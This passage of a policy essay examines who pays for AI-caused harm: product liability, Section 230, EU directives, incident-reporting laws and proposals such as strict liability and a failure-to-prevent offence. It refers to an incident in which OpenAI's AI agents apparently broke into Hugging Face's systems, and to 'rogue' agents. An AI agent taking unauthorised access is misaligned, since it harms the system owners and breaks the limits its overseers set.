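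American courts have traditionally treated standalone software as a service, which keeps it outside these rules, but they apply the rules more readily to software inside a physical product. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance software, the first such verdict in America, according to Haykel. Car makers had usually avoided liability by blaming the driver who was supposed to be watching. Haykel argues that the developer of an AI agent will find that defence harder to use, because people buy agents to work unsupervised.

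The ruling in the Garcia case let claims over Character.AI's design proceed, which suggests that courts may extend product liability to chatbots. Congress could settle the question. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act* describes a bill that would classify AI systems as products and let people harmed by them sue in federal court. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the bill in September 2025. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

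Even if software is a product, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act may protect the developer. This 1996 law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a forum is generally not liable for its users' posts. Courts have not settled whether it protects AI developers, and the Garcia ruling left the question open because Character.AI relied on the First Amendment instead. A chatbot's developer has a weak argument because its own model composed the answer. A voice-cloning company's argument is somewhat stronger because the fraudster typed the words and uploaded the sample, though the company's software created the fake speech. Plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 by suing over the product's design instead of what it said.

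### Europe's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles the dispute over whether software is a product. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on a customer's computer or online. The directive applies to products put on the market from December 9, 2026. The 1985 rules still cover older products, so courts will have to apply both for years.

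A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. The directive makes this easier for people who cannot inspect how the product works. Once they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

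If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. In very complex cases, claimants who still face excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link need to show only that it is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A company cannot reduce what it owes under the directive by showing that someone else's act contributed to the damage. If the developer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue its importer or authorised representative, which makes it easier to collect compensation.

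None of this would help the grandparents, because the directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. Hugging Face could not use the directive either, because only individuals can claim compensation under it. The directive also excludes free, open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

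Victims of deliberate misuse would also have to persuade a court that the missing safeguard was a defect. Courts consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, but the examples in the directive's preamble are inattentive machine operators and children, not criminals.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have filled part of the gap. It would have set rules on disclosure and presumed causation for claims based on fault, which could have included claims for financial losses in countries whose courts compensate them. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note, so fraud victims must rely on each country's ordinary law.

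### Laws that require incident reports

Other laws require developers to report serious incidents to officials. Victims get no money from a report, but it can give a regulator evidence that outsiders could not gather. The main duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models are:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
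| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| Enforced by | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's. The EU has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and policing. In 2026 it postponed the main rules for these systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The reporting duty will have little effect before those dates.

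Under the AI Act, a serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Herbosch, writing for LawAI, finds that "property" apparently means physical objects, so this definition alone would not cover the Hugging Face break-in. The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models also lists serious cybersecurity breaches, but companies can choose whether to sign it.

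The American laws target catastrophes, which is why Arnold and Llerena doubted that they covered the break-in. They also require little of a developer's safeguards. SB 53 sets no particular standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, according to a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that under the law a company could openly do almost nothing, or drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. ARI expects that without outside checks, the state will act only in fairly egregious cases.

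California's SB 53 makes a developer's promises partly enforceable. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its published safety framework or misleads the public about following it. The state also protects employees who report dangers. New York instead requires developers to register, and its law covers only models that companies develop or operate at least partly in the state, according to the *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

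Neither law would help the grandparents, because both cover only models trained with far more computing power than a voice generator needs, and neither lets victims sue.

### Whether Congress will override the states

Congress can replace state AI laws with a national one, which lawyers call preemption. President Trump cannot repeal a state law, but in December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

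The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. According to Capitol Releases, it would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Commerce Department official. The audits would address ARI's complaint that nobody checks what companies say, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

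The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would leave general law in place, which should include negligence claims. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, points out that, as the bill is drafted, the ban on state rules could remain even if a court struck down the federal transparency duties, which would leave developers with neither set of rules to follow.

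A Senate draft from September 2026 would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A federal duty of care could help victims if they were allowed to sue over it. If only a federal agency could enforce it, victims would depend on that agency's priorities.

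Trump has relied on voluntary promises. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House on September 29, 2026, and that Trump called them "morally binding". Because the commitments are only morally binding, a victim cannot sue a company for breaking them.

### Whether developers should answer for their users' crimes

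Opponents of developer liability argue that the fraudster chose to lie, picked the victims and kept the money, so the fraudster should pay. The usual reply is that two parties can be at fault for the same harm. Kierans and colleagues want AI developers to carry responsibility similar to that of nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm that other people cause if the operators failed to secure their plants. The comparison is more persuasive for models that could help someone cause a disaster than for a voice generator, whose misuse usually harms one family or company at a time.

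Liability could also discourage useful work. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that AI brings benefits to people who never pay the developer, so a company that had to pay for every harm might build less than society would want. The problem is worse for open models, because someone who publishes a model's weights cannot later block people who misuse it and may earn nothing from the release. If every download carried the risk of a lawsuit, only rich companies might publish models.

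Supporters of liability answer that negligence requires only reasonable care, which an open developer can take by testing a model before release. But even a careful developer may have to pay lawyers to prove that it took care, and the expense could ruin a university or volunteer group. Europe's exemption for non-commercial open-source software is a sensible compromise, though people harmed by that software lose a possible source of compensation.

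A court usually asks whether the company could foresee the general type of harm, not the exact crime. Developers also object that nobody can predict everything people will do with a general-purpose model. They are right, but after the celebrity voice clones of 2023 and the fake Biden call, a voice company cannot plausibly say it did not foresee impersonation. The objection is stronger against strict liability, which could make a developer pay for a harm that no reasonable expert had imagined.

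The best argument for liability is that the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply should pay for it. Haykel applies this economic idea, known as the "least-cost avoider", to developers, who control a system's design and safeguards. One consent check could protect every family at once. Otherwise, each family must agree on a secret password and remember it during a frightening call.

Someone other than the developer is sometimes better placed to prevent the harm. A fraudulent email written by a chatbot may look like any other business email, and the chatbot's developer cannot see whether the recipient sends money, while the recipient's bank can notice an unusual transfer and delay it. Courts and legislators therefore need to ask who could have stopped a particular misuse, since the answer may differ for faked voices, fraudulent emails and hacking.

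Supporters of liability also point out that fraudsters often disappear or spend the money, so victims who can sue only them usually get nothing. Opponents reply that having money does not make a company guilty, and that honest customers would pay higher prices. Both points are fair, but without liability, the victims pay for a risk they did not choose and that earned the company money. The dispute is therefore over which innocent people should bear the cost, and customers at least benefit from the product.

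### What the proposals would change

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants to remove the need to prove carelessness. Slabe (2026) explains in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that Weil would treat developing the most advanced AI like keeping wild animals, whose owners must pay for the harm the animals cause, however careful the owners were. Under this rule, OpenAI would have to pay for any damage its agents did to Hugging Face. Courts could adopt the rule without new legislation, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and usually do not apply it to products after a sale.

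Strict liability does not help if the victim chooses not to sue, as Hugging Face did. But on September 29, 2026, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an order against unauthorised access instead of damages (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The group may struggle to establish standing, because the law normally gives the right to sue to the computer's owner or lessee.

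A prosecutor does not need a willing victim, and Slabe proposes a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. The prosecutor would have to prove two things:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by law.
2. The defendant developed and deployed the system, which includes using it internally.

The company would escape conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe borrows this structure from a 2023 British law on companies that fail to prevent fraud. The burden of proof is on the company because the company has the evidence. After a conviction, a court could order the withdrawal of a model or supervise the company's safety programme.

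Slabe rejects criminal liability without a due-care defence, because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the meaning of a conviction and discourage useful work. He expects few convictions but hopes the threat of one will change how companies behave. The threat can only do this if courts define "reasonable precautions" clearly enough for companies to know what to do. The offence would also fit an AI agent's hacking better than voice-clone fraud, where the developer could argue that the caller caused the loss.

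Mihailis Diamantis would instead count some acts of AI systems as the company's own. American companies can already be guilty of crimes that employees commit at work for the company's benefit. Diamantis would extend this rule to AI systems that a company controls and whose actions benefit it, and would infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that a pattern may be hard to prove and that a company's safeguards would not affect its guilt. The proposal would also do little about a voice clone that a customer controls.

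Senators have concentrated on hacking. Roll Call reports that Hawley's planned bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also apply criminal hacking penalties to AI companies and to users who deploy agents to commit crimes. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced the legislation by October 1 (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). At a hearing the day before, the law professor Paul Ohm raised the problem of proving intent under existing hacking laws.

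Recklessness is easier to prove than intent but harder to prove than negligence, because it usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. Internal warnings, such as those OpenAI employees reportedly gave executives, would therefore be important evidence. Hawley's summary of his position, "if you break it, you pay for it", describes strict liability, which is tougher than his own bill. Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability. Other Republicans on the subcommittee mostly stressed the need to compete with China.

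Haykel suggests a smaller change to ordinary lawsuits. If victims showed that an AI agent had departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice, a court would presume the developer liable until it proved otherwise. This resembles Europe's new presumptions and would help most where the developer holds the evidence.

Some legislators would reduce developers' liability in exchange for better safety practices. Under California's SB 813, as amended in May 2025, developers that passed a private audit would have gained a defence against some injury claims. Haykel warns that auditors competing for clients might lower their standards. A better version, based on an idea from Weil, would protect developers only from claims by their customers. Other people, who never agreed to the risk, could still sue.

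A no-fault fund would pay victims without requiring proof that anyone was careless. America's vaccine injury programme has paid over $4 billion this way since the 1980s. An AI fund could compensate the grandparents quickly if it covered fraud, but administrators would have little data for setting contributions. Like insurance, the fund could weaken deterrence. Haykel points to America's oil spill fund, which can pay victims first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Tracing would matter at that later stage, to identify which developer to charge.

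The proposals would strengthen different steps between tracing and payment:

| Proposal | What it would make easier | What could still stop the grandparents |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Bringing a product claim | Proving a defect despite the fraudster's role |
| Weil's strict liability | Winning without proof of carelessness | The fraudster's role and the purely financial loss |
| Slabe's offence | Acting when victims do not sue | The harm threshold and the fraudster's role |
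| Diamantis's rule | Convicting a company for its AI's acts | The customer controlled the clone |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Penalising AI hacking | The crime was fraud, not hacking |
| FRONTIER Act | Finding out what developers did | It focuses on catastrophic risks |
| Haykel's presumption | Proving fault with little inside information | The purely financial loss |
| No-fault fund | Paying victims without a trial | The fund might not cover fraud |

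In the earlier example of a $6 million penalty and a $500,000 safeguard, a law that made every lawsuit succeed but changed nothing else would raise the expected sanction from $9,000 to only $30,000. If investigators traced 90% of harms and half of those led to a lawsuit, the same law would raise the expected sanction from $405,000 to $1.35 million, and the safeguard would easily pay for itself.
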